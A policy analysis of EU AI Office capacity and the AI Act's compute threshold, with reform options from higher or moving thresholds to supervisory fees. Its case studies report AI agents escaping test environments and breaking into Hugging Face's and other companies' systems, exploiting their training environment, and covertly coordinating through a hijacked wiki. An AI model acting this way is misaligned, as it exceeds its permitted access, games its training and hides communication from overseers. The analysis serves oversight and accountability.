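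## Does wide coverage weaken oversight of the most dangerous models?

Each day that an official spends on a model like K3.1 Pro is a day less for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. As more models cross the 10^25 line, the AI Office could end up supervising the most dangerous ones less well because it has so many others to deal with. This dilution argument has four steps:

1. The Office's staff is fixed in the short run.
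2. Every model above the line takes up some staff time.
3. Most models above the line are trailing models.
4. Frontier models therefore get less time than they would under a higher line.

The Office missed its hiring target for 2025 and its next 40 or so posts are for 2027, which is good evidence that staff numbers are fixed for now. Each model takes some staff time, since officials have to register every notification and read every incident report. The Commission has published no figures on how much, so any estimate is an assumption.

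Trailing models will almost certainly be the majority by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for that date is 165 models worldwide, and only about 15 new ones a year come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. Today, however, half or more of the supervised models may still be close to the frontier. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the 20 to 40 models that must already comply in full are at most 16 months old. At 15 a year, about 20 models near the frontier by training compute should have appeared worldwide in that time.

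The table shows the share of the safety unit's casework days that trailing models would take away from frontier models. The shares are based on the earlier guess that the unit has 4,800 casework days a year.

| Trailing models | 5 days each | 10 days each | 20 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (roughly today) | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 73 (end of 2028, if models leave after two years) | 8% | 15% | 30% |
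| 150 (end of 2028, if no models leave) | 16% | 31% | 63% |

On these figures, dilution is small now but could be large in two years. The workload will also jump in August 2027, when up to 35 older models have to comply. At ten staff days each, they would take 350 days, or 7% of the unit's staff time for the year.

Lost time matters only if officials would have used it to find or prevent something. Two episodes in 2026 give some idea of whether they would have.

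### Three months without access to Mythos

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but considered its hacking skills too dangerous for a general release. It gave the model only to selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, according to *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS.

No EU body was among the first recipients of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic discussed its models with Commission officials in April. In May it declined a meeting about Mythos with MEPs and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* contrasts this with OpenAI, which had just offered the Commission access to one of its models. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)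 reported that Commission officials then planned to visit San Francisco on 28 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could have access.

ENISA still had to wait for access because the two sides first had to agree on how the Europeans would keep it secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The US government then ordered Anthropic to take Mythos and its more restricted public version, Fable 5, offline worldwide, citing a claimed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). On 1 July, almost eleven weeks after the first reports of talks, the Commission confirmed that the offer had not yet led to access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

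The number of models covered had almost nothing to do with this delay. The Office could not yet open formal cases against anyone, so models behind the frontier can't have taken up much of its time, and a higher compute threshold would not have given ENISA access any sooner. As Christoph points out, the Office could only engage with companies informally before 2 August, so Anthropic was free to refuse. Virkkunen gave Parliament much the same explanation when she stressed that access would become mandatory in August.

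A lack of preparation explains a little more. The EU had no arrangements ready for handling a model like Mythos securely, although the safety unit's technical staff, who come particularly from cybersecurity, were better equipped for it than for a model with dangerous skills in biology. By mid-June the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos Preview and found that it completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, CEPS reports. The institute can't demand access to a model, but its size and testing record presumably made it easier for Anthropic to agree.

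The Commission maintained that a model could fall within its reach even if Europeans couldn't buy it. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in April that the Code obliges Anthropic to assess risks from a service that "may or may not" be offered in Europe, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). That commitment does not entitle officials to use the model, but in May Regnier promised that the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began.

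Those powers have been in force for four months, but the Commission says it has sent Anthropic only requests for information, so it has apparently not compelled access to Mythos. Compulsion might not have worked in June anyway, because a company cannot obey both governments if the US forbids it to share a model and the EU fines it for refusing.

### The breach at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for an internal test of hacking skills, and the models went to extreme lengths to obtain the answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, and a more capable model it had not yet released.

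The escape happened between 11 and 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and that OpenAI said five days later that its models were. OpenAI did not know of its models' involvement until it saw Hugging Face's post, according to Reuters' sources, cited in ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

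This sequence may reconcile two accounts of how the EU found out. MEP Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company's blog post. But on 31 July, a Commission official told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both could be true if the EU first read about the attack in Hugging Face's post and OpenAI then contacted the Commission before making its own announcement. Contact by then would also have met the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, counted from when OpenAI reportedly found out.

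Even if OpenAI reported on time in July, the Office lacked earlier information that could have helped. In May, OpenAI's models had escaped from another test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the Act required. A prompt report would have given the Office about two months' warning before the attack on Hugging Face. The Office couldn't yet have forced OpenAI to change anything, but it could have asked how the company contained its models.

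OpenAI had other warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit parts of their environment when their normal tools weren't working, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. Someone with access to the training records might have noticed this, but an AI Office official relying on Model Reports would not have, even with few other reports to read.

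In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts on it, partly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September and has since filed a report with the EU. The incident dates from the spring, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The reporting rules are part of the problem. The Code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' posts fits neither category well, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes. But a supervisor worried about loss of control would want to know about agents that secretly coordinate.

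The strongest argument that wide coverage weakens oversight comes from the weeks after the breach. In August the Office wrote to more than 30 companies, mostly about copyright. Some of the lawyers who worked on those letters could perhaps have helped with OpenAI's incident instead. But the copyright duties apply to every GPAI provider, whatever its training compute, so raising the 10^25 FLOP threshold would not have reduced that work.

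A shortage of experts probably slowed the Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. More investigators might have shortened them, though the Office also spent part of the time waiting for the companies and dealing with an unsettled legal question.

### Can the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The Act's duties depend on three connected definitions, which Huxiu's legal commentary sets out. The term "GPAI model" excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A provider is a company that places a GPAI model on the market under its own name, and "placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time. A company that has kept a model in-house could therefore argue that it has no duties for that model yet.

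The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties apply for a model's whole life, starting with its large pre-training run. Article 55 supports this reading because it explicitly covers risks from a model's development. The duty to notify also supports it, since it can fall months before release. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment of sale.

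The answer probably depends on where the model came from:

- If it is a new version from the same pre-training run as a model already on the EU market, the Commission's guidelines treat the two as one model, and the duties apply in full.
- If it comes from a new run and the company plans to release it in the EU, the Commission has a good argument based on Article 55 and the duty to notify, but no court has tested it.
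- If the company never intends to release it, the research exclusion probably applies, unless the company uses the model internally in a way that is essential to its products or affects people's rights in the EU.

Part of the Hugging Face case may therefore be easier than commentators suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol was not a pre-release model, so the exclusion is a much weaker defence for it. The case is harder for the more capable model that took part, and may depend on which pre-training run produced that model.

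Even on the Commission's reading, some of its powers are poorly suited to models that nobody has bought. Recalling such a model, for example, would achieve little. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators specify which measures they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the company fixes the safety problem. A fine would work better than a recall for these models because it doesn't depend on whether they are for sale.

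None of this depends on how many models the Office supervises. Even if the threshold were high enough to cover only five models, OpenAI's lawyers could make the same argument about a sixth that was still in testing.

### Criticism in the autumn, and the Commission's answers

The summer's incidents drew sharp criticism in September from Axel Voss, the MEP who had wanted 200 enforcement staff. He accused the Commission of failing to keep pace with AI. Voss belongs to the same German party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and is considered an ally, so he had little reason to embarrass her. According to Uuk, he also found her annual State of the Union speech not ambitious enough on digital matters and said the Commission had neglected liability for harm caused by AI.

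The New York Times published a broader critique on 27 September, based on more than 20 interviews. In Uuk's summary, the newspaper described the AI Act as a former blueprint that had become a cautionary tale. It reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act, the EU had postponed important rules, and shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. It was unclear, according to the article, whether the Act covered the Hugging Face breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before release. The article also reported that the Office was still building the technical knowledge it needed.

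Others made narrower complaints. Benifei told Soares that the Office had the legal powers it needed but lacked political backing, resources and expertise. Uuk himself wrote that requests for information were a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. The November open letter urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, fines and removal from the market follow the requests.

The Commission mostly replied by listing its powers. In September, a spokesperson was asked about a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development, and said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. On 11 September, Regnier said it was high time for the companies to get their advanced models under control. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that he called the Act "fully enforced" and said the Commission could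 restrict or recall models in extreme cases. The Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU. Virkkunen promised to keep enforcing the rules and called for closer cooperation between national AI safety organisations.

These replies don't really answer the criticism. Voss and Benifei asked whether the Office has the staff and working methods to use its powers, and "fully enforced" overstated what the Office had done, since it had so far sent one round of questions under the Act. The Commission's claim that the Act covers a model's whole life was stronger, but the Commission will have to defend it in an actual case.

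None of these critics is reported to have blamed the number of models. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter did warn about it, but they were thinking of a future in which the threshold covers hundreds of models. The lack of complaints about current numbers is only weak evidence against dilution, because journalists and politicians are more likely to notice a hacked company than a safety unit with too much to read. Still, if trailing models were already taking much of the unit's time, its managers would have had good reason to say so when Parliament asked about their capacity.

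### Reasons to keep the coverage wide

The Office's attention is spread less thinly than the number of models suggests. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made more than half the models on Epoch's list, so officials who know those three companies well already know much of what they need to supervise those models. The other nine developers made only one or two models each, but officials still have to learn about every one of those companies. If growth comes mainly from newcomers, as Kumar and Manning expect, the advantage of knowing a few large developers will shrink every year.

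Another reply is that trailing models take little time to supervise, which may be right, but nobody outside the Office can check it. An old model on OpenAI's servers might need two days a year, given the Code's exemptions. The first model from a company that hasn't signed the Code, answers slowly and writes in another language might need 40 days. The table's ten-day column could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and by 2028 an error that large would determine whether dilution is a nuisance or a serious problem.

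Wide coverage also gives officials a register of companies that are catching up. A company that reserves chips for its first training run above 10^25 FLOP must notify the Office, often months before the model's release. Leaderboards can't give this early notice because they list only models that already exist. But the register is useful only if companies comply, and it records compute rather than danger, so it would not have shown the jump in hacking skills from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

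The strongest reason to keep the threshold at 10^25 FLOP is that a higher one would miss fast followers. On the rough figures used earlier, K3 took around 10^25 FLOP to train. That is well below a threshold of 10^26, although K3's general ability was only about three months behind the frontier when its weights were released. The Commission could still designate such a model individually, but officials would first have to notice it and build a case, which could easily take more time than reading the documents that a supervised provider has to send.

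### Watching only the famous companies

Judging by public information, the Office focused its attention narrowly in 2026. It spent the spring talking to Anthropic about Mythos, and it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. This doesn't fit the dilution argument, which depends on officials spreading their attention too widely.

Other companies also had incidents. According to Soares, Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and Borak mentions hacking incidents involving Meta's models. Public accounts of the incident inquiries don't mention Google or Meta. Both may have received questions privately, or their incidents may have been less serious. But if scrutiny depends on press coverage, a company can avoid it by testing and disclosing less, which is easier for a less famous company than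 for Google.

The August requests are some evidence against this worry, because they went to far more companies than the few well-known ones. But most of the requests were about copyright and training data, so they don't show that officials are examining the dangerous capabilities of lesser-known models.

Outsiders can also direct the Office's attention to particular models through the complaints and Scientific Panel alerts already described. The EU AI Act Newsletter explains that national authorities can ask the Commission to act as well. These routes work best for models that many Europeans already use. A capable open-weight model has few business customers who could complain in the first week after its release, and the panel's members may not have tested it yet.

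### How much dilution explains

Spreading oversight across many models was not the main problem in 2026. With Mythos, the EU lacked the power to demand access and had made no arrangements for using it, and then the US government intervened. With Hugging Face, the Office did not receive the report that might have warned it, and its lawyers later had to work out whether the Act covered models in testing. A shortage of experts made both episodes worse, but other duties seem to have taken up more of their time than less advanced models did.

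If the Office stopped supervising today's trailing models, it would free about 150 working days a year, at ten days per model. That is little more than one person's casework, so hiring two more specialists would strengthen oversight of the frontier models more than raising the threshold would.

Two episodes are a small sample, and both began before the Office had any enforcement powers or any duty to deal with models from before August 2025, so they are weak evidence of how it will cope when those models must also comply. By the end of 2028, 150 trailing models at ten days each would take 1,500 days, the casework of 12 or 13 people in a unit that now has about 40. If nothing changes by then, dilution could well become one of the Office's main problems.

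## Ways to bring workload and capacity back into line

The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. Under Kumar and Manning's median forecast, there are about two models above 10^25 FLOP per staff member today, and there will be about four by the end of 2028. The EU can lower that ratio by supervising fewer models or hiring more people. Most of the detailed proposals so far would reduce the number of models supervised.

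### Raising the line to 10^26

The quickest change is to amend the compute threshold, which needs no new law. Article 51(3) requires the European Commission to do this by delegated act "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a rule the Commission adopts to update parts of a law that the European Parliament and the Council have left to it. Under Article 97, the Commission first consults experts from the member states. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If neither objects, the act enters into force.

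The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of reasons for changing the threshold. It doesn't mention a shortage of staff, so the Commission would have to justify a higher threshold by pointing to advances in frontier models. That should be easy, since the largest publicly known training run used about 50 times the current threshold.

A Commission planning document seen by the press in February tentatively scheduled a delegated act on the threshold for 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. By early December there was no sign of the act. Even if the Commission adopted it that month, it would normally not enter into force before March 2027.

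*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a higher threshold. This external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, which does not represent the Commission's position, recommends 10^26 FLOP because the current threshold covers older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Erben, Negele and colleagues think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

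Independent experts who helped draft the Code's safety chapter also asked for a higher threshold and a dramatic increase in the Office's staff, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, also proposed 10^26.

The table shows Kumar and Manning's median counts of models worldwide and, in brackets, the number of models per member of a 40-person safety unit.

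| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 77 (1.9) | 24 (0.6) | 2 (0.1) |
| 2027 | 117 (2.9) | 47 (1.2) | 10 (0.3) |
| 2028 | 165 (4.1) | 81 (2.0) | 27 (0.7) |

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would cut the number of models above it by more than two-thirds today and by about half at the end of 2028. But the relief would last only about two years, because by the end of 2028, 81 models would exceed 10^26, slightly more than exceed 10^25 now. To keep the number near 24, the Commission would have to raise the threshold again, to 10^27, by then.

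Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would reduce the Office's workload more if it took effect before August 2027, the deadline for older models to comply. Nearly all of those models are below 10^26, so the Office would never have to supervise most of them as systemic-risk models. Kumar and Manning knew of only two publicly available models above that level in April 2025.

Whether the Commission should raise the 10^25 FLOP threshold depends on the threshold's purpose, which Erben and colleagues leave open. If it is meant to help officials see what is coming next, it should rise with the largest training runs. If it is meant to cover every model with a given level of capability, it should fall, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which supports the first reading. However,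 the Act's duties fit the second better, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after a more capable one appears.

Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort and use other rules to deal with capabilities that spread to cheaper models. One of those rules lets the Commission designate individual models, a power it would need for fast followers such as Kimi K3. If K3 lost its systemic-risk status, its provider would no longer have the heavier duties, and the exemption for open-source models could also apply. The provider might then no longer have to give the Office technical documentation, which officials would want to read before deciding whether to designate the model.

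Raising the threshold could also be politically awkward. Parliament might object to looser rules so soon after the breach at Hugging Face, even though OpenAI's newest models would probably stay above the new threshold. Mistral is the only EU company on Epoch's list, and its models there would probably fall below the threshold, which American companies could see as favouritism.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

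Instead of raising a fixed number every two years, the Commission could tie the threshold to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning give an example in which the regulator looks up the largest existing model every three months. For the next three months, the rules apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute:

threshold = largest training run ÷ 10

Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would now be about 5 × 10^25. The median forecast is that about 15 new models a year would exceed it. Lowering the threshold to about a thirtieth of the largest run would raise that forecast to between 20 and 24 models a year, and raising the threshold to about a third would cut the forecast to between six and eight.

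If models stay in the class once they enter it, 15 new models a year add up to 45 after three years. The total levels off only if models leave the class when the frontier has moved far enough past them.

A rough calculation shows how large the class would then be. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, a model that starts at the frontier leaves after about 1.6 years, and one that starts just above the threshold leaves almost at once. With models spread evenly between the two on a logarithmic scale, the average stay is about 0.8 years:

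15 models a year × 0.8 years ≈ 12 models

With twelve models in the class, the safety unit would have more than three people per model, instead of one person for every four models. That number assumes the largest training run keeps growing at its past rate. If it only doubled each year, models would stay in the class twice as long, and the class would have about 25 members. If it stopped growing, models would never leave. Growth seems to have slowed since Grok 4, so the class could well exceed twelve.

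The formula also relies on the amount of compute used in the largest training run, which companies keep secret. The Grok 4 figure is an outside estimate. Providers that notify the Office give it compute figures, but not for models they don't plan to offer in the EU. If the Office published a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply it by ten and learn how much compute the leading company had used.

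A single company could also shift the threshold for everyone else. If one developer trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP and exempt almost every other known model. Erben and colleagues worry that leading laboratories would disclose their training runs strategically to influence the threshold. They suggest basing it on the overall trend in frontier training compute, which would be more robust and reveal less about any one company.

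The most serious fault of a moving threshold is that providers would no longer have duties for some models that are as capable as before. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the case for it depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. Relative position matters a good deal for harmful uses that defenders can prepare for, such as exploiting known software flaws. It probably matters much less for biological weapons, because a society can't protect its population as readily as a company can patch software.

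The AI developer Cohere called for "dynamic rather than static thresholds" in *The Limits of Thresholds*. Erben and colleagues list the idea among their options but lean towards continuous assessment by an expert body. It is uncertain whether the Commission could put a formula into a delegated act, since Article 51(3) allows it to amend thresholds but doesn't mention replacing them with a method of calculation.

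Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year. If each update required a separate act, Parliament or the Council could take the full six-month objection period to consider it, so one change might take effect just as the next review began. A single act with scheduled increases, for example to 10^26 FLOP in 2027 and 3 × 10^26 in 2028, would avoid repeated objection periods and let companies plan. The Commission would need to correct the schedule if training runs grew faster or slower than expected.

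### Tests of what a model can do

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argued that training compute was then the most suitable metric for finding models that deserve scrutiny, because it correlates with both capabilities and risks. By November 2025, the Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) had warned that compute might quickly become a poor proxy for risk.

Erben and colleagues describe a scenario in which companies stop training larger base models and instead improve existing ones with post-training that uses little compute, so capabilities rise while total compute hardly changes. They wrote that this would invalidate compute-based governance entirely, but saw no signs of it in 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro's jump in hacking skills after further post-training looks like an early sign, although Moonshot may have used a lot of compute for that post-training.

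The alternative is to classify models by what they can do. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a method in another study for the Joint Research Centre. According to the summary in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, it works roughly like this:

1. Collect existing models' scores on a varied set of tests, such as MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), GPQA-diamond (graduate-level science), MATH-level-5 (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming).
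2. Use principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds what the scores have in common, to extract a measure of general capability and give each test a weight.
3. Combine a new model's scores using those weights, and compare the result with a threshold based on a reference model.

The enforcement authority chooses the reference model, and that choice determines how many models qualify. If the Office chose a leading model from 2023, many small, efficient models below 10^25 FLOP would qualify and the workload would grow. If it chose Kimi K3.1 Pro and measured models on the general index that Raschka used to compare open and closed models, no model available to the public before September 2026 would qualify.

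The legal route is fairly simple because Article 51 already refers to benchmarks, and the Commission can supplement them by delegated act. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that the Commission had put off work on the criteria for designating systemic-risk models, so this reform seems further away than a higher compute threshold.

Relying on capability tests also has practical problems. Tests go out of date when most strong models get nearly everything right, as happened with HumanEval. The lobbying paper in the German register cites this turnover as a reason to make capability tests an optional alternative and keep compute as the main measure for now. Companies would also have a reason to make their models score badly, and the Office would lose the early notice that a compute threshold provides.

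Tests would be more useful for removing models from the systemic-risk class than for deciding which ones enter it. A provider can already argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but officials have to judge each argument from scratch. If the Commission published a set of tests and a score below which it would normally accept the argument, companies whose models lag behind the most capable ones could all use the same procedure, and officials could check the results in days. The tests would have to cover dangerous skills as well as general ability.

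Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposed using a model's number of users as a further indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. This would help address the risk of manipulation, but it would add models to the systemic-risk class unless the Commission raised the compute threshold at the same time.

### The developer's size or spending

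A threshold could also apply to the company. California's SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and have annual revenue of more than $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. An earlier bill, SB 1047 of 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

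A threshold based on spending instead of FLOP would account for the falling price of computation. If prices fell by a third each year, a training run that cost €30 million in 2024 would cost about €6 million in 2028, and the EU's FLOP threshold would cover companies with much smaller budgets than lawmakers had in mind.

A revenue test would barely reduce the Office's workload, because most developers of models above 10^25 FLOP are large. Even if Inflection, Mistral and Zhipu all fell below the revenue threshold, 27 of the 33 models on Epoch's list would remain. A €100 million threshold for training spending would remove more models, but officials would have to audit training budgets, and companies could argue about whether failed experiments and salaries count.

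Both tests could also miss the companies the Office most needs to watch. A small laboratory can release a capable open-weight model, and a developer that trains cheaply by building on someone else's model might never reach the spending limit.

The best reason to regulate companies rather than individual models is to close the gap in oversight of models still in testing. Duties that applied to a developer as a whole could cover its internal use of AI and its research models, including models it never released. OpenAI's lawyers would have much less room to argue that an unreleased model was outside the law. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act, because its systemic-risk duties depend on the classification of a model. The change would probably improve oversight more than it reduced the workload.

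### A fee on providers

The remaining approach is to let the Office grow along with its workload. The EU already does this for very large online platforms and search engines. Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the Commission each year estimates the cost of supervising them and divides it among them, mainly by their number of users in the EU. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the preceding year.

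The first annual supervisory fee under the Digital Services Act raised about €45 million, almost as much as the AI Office's €46.5 million budget. Meta and TikTok challenged their shares in court. Meta complained that loss-making companies pay nothing, however many users they have, so profitable companies have to cover the cost of supervising them.

In September 2025, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting the two companies' fees because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in those decisions when it should have used a delegated act. The court did not reject the fee itself, and it temporarily kept the decisions in effect so that the Commission could correct the procedure.

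The AI Act doesn't allow the Commission to charge GPAI providers for supervision, though it can charge member states for the Scientific Panel's advice. Fines don't fund supervision either, because they normally go into the EU's general budget. For the AI systems that the Omnibus moved to the Office, the Commission proposed to pay for the extra staff from its Digital Europe Programme, where they would compete with other projects for money.

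Copying the DSA's profit-based cap on fees would work badly for AI. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so it could owe up to $50 million, enough to pay for the whole Office. OpenAI has run at a loss for years, so it would owe nothing, although it has eight models on Epoch's list and has taken up a good deal of officials' time.

A fee per model would match the workload more closely. At an assumed €100,000 per person a year, the 200 people needed for 165 models in the earlier calculation would cost €20 million, or about €120,000 per model. That is 0.4% of the cost of a €30 million training run. If the fee also covered the €300,000 guessed earlier for independent testing, it would still be less than 1.5% of that cost, and officials could choose the testers themselves.

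Companies might respond to a per-model fee by withdrawing old models, which would reduce the workload further. They might also describe several models as versions of one. A fixed charge per company plus a smaller one per model would weaken the incentive to do this and fit the workload better, since some of the work arises per company and some per model.

The DSA's history gives some reason to expect a better-funded supervisor to act sooner. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the DSA's duties taking effect, followed by cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, though none led to a fine in the first year. He adds that the DSA team had more staff and experience from competition law, which the AI Office couldn't acquire quickly even with money from a fee. Because hiring is slow, the office would probably have to spend most of the fee revenue on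 contractors in the first year or two.

Introducing a fee would require amending the Act, which may take less time than people assume. The Commission published its draft of the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*. Parliament and the Council signed the final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. However, they were rushing to postpone other rules before a deadline, and few companies lobby as hard for a new fee as for a delay.

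### Two tiers, as in banking

Banking supervisors faced a similar problem on a larger scale. Since 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the significant banks in the euro area and in other EU countries that join the scheme. These banks belong to just over 110 groups, which hold more than 80% of the participating countries' banking assets. National authorities supervise about 2,000 smaller banks under the ECB's general oversight, and the ECB can take over the supervision of any of them if necessary.

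A bank normally counts as significant if it has more than €30 billion in assets, is important to a country's economy, does a lot of business across borders or has received direct aid from the euro area's rescue fund. The ECB also supervises at least the three most significant banks in each country. These criteria combine absolute size with relative importance, unlike the AI Act's single compute threshold.

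The ECB has more than 1,000 supervisory staff, or at least nine for each significant group, and national officials work alongside them in joint teams. Banks pay for this through fees of more than €600 million a year. The AI Office's two enforcement units have 71 people for the twelve developers on Epoch's list, or about six for each. If the number of developers doubled to 24 and staffing did not change, there would be about three for each.

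If the Office kept the 20 most important models and national authorities took the other 145 expected by the end of 2028, the safety unit would have two people per model. But national authorities would need their own specialists. A team of three in each of the 27 member states would require 81 people, twice as many as the safety unit has, and few of those teams would include both a biologist and a security expert.

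The Commission's own figures also suggest that decentralising takes more staff. For the AI systems moved by the Omnibus, it estimated that the Office would need 53 extra full-time posts, 15 of them filled by reassigning existing staff, whereas doing the same work nationally would have taken 117.

Banks have branches and supervisors in the countries where they operate, but most large AI developers are based outside the EU, so their cases might collect in whichever country they chose for their EU representative. Christoph describes how dividing work among 27 national authorities slowed enforcement of the EU's data protection law, partly because some had too few resources. Many member states have been late even to name their contact points for the AI Act, so a national tier looks like a poor choice for now.

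The EU could instead amend the Act to create two tiers, both supervised by the Office. Developers would notify the Office of every model above 10^25 FLOP and report serious incidents, but the full duties would apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP or designated by the Commission. On the median forecast for the end of 2028, the upper tier would have 81 models and the lower tier 84. If each lower-tier model took two days of officials' time a year, they would have 57 days for each upper-tier model, compared with 29 if they divided their time equally among all 165.

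That is only two days less than if the Commission simply raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, and the lower tier would let officials keep their register of companies that are catching up. They would still have to notice when a lower-tier model became dangerous and designate it in time, which for open-weight models means before release. The lower tier should therefore probably include a short dangerous-capability test for any model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

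This version is the strongest, but the Commission can't create it through a delegated act, which can change the threshold but not the duties attached to it. The Commission could raise the threshold first and ask companies that sign the Code to keep notifying it of smaller models voluntarily, but the companies it knows least about would be the least likely to do so.

### The review due in 2028

Article 112 requires the Commission to evaluate the AI Office by 2 August 2028. The Commission must assess whether the Office has enough powers to do its job, and whether the EU should upgrade it and increase its resources. It then reports to Parliament and the Council. A wider review of the Act, due a year later, must consider whether the EU needs a separate agency to fix any problems with enforcement.

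The Commission's first review is due by August 2028, which is late for a decision about staff. The median forecast implies about 145 models above 10^25 FLOP worldwide by then. The EU's next long-term budget starts in January 2028, so governments will have settled its main figures before the Commission reports. If the review led to a new law as quickly as the Omnibus, the law would arrive in spring 2029, and the first people hired under it might start in 2030.

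The Commission will also be judging part of itself, so it may be reluctant to report that the Office has failed, although it could welcome a reason to ask for more money. A separate agency would be more independent and could charge fees, as the EU's securities regulator does for supervising credit rating agencies. But setting one up takes years, and many of its first staff would probably come from the Office.

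The Commission is free to start the evaluation early. The most useful preparation would be to record how many staff days each notification, Model Report and incident takes. With two years of these figures, the Commission could base a fee or hiring target on actual work, and Parliament could check whether raising the threshold had freed as much staff time as promised.
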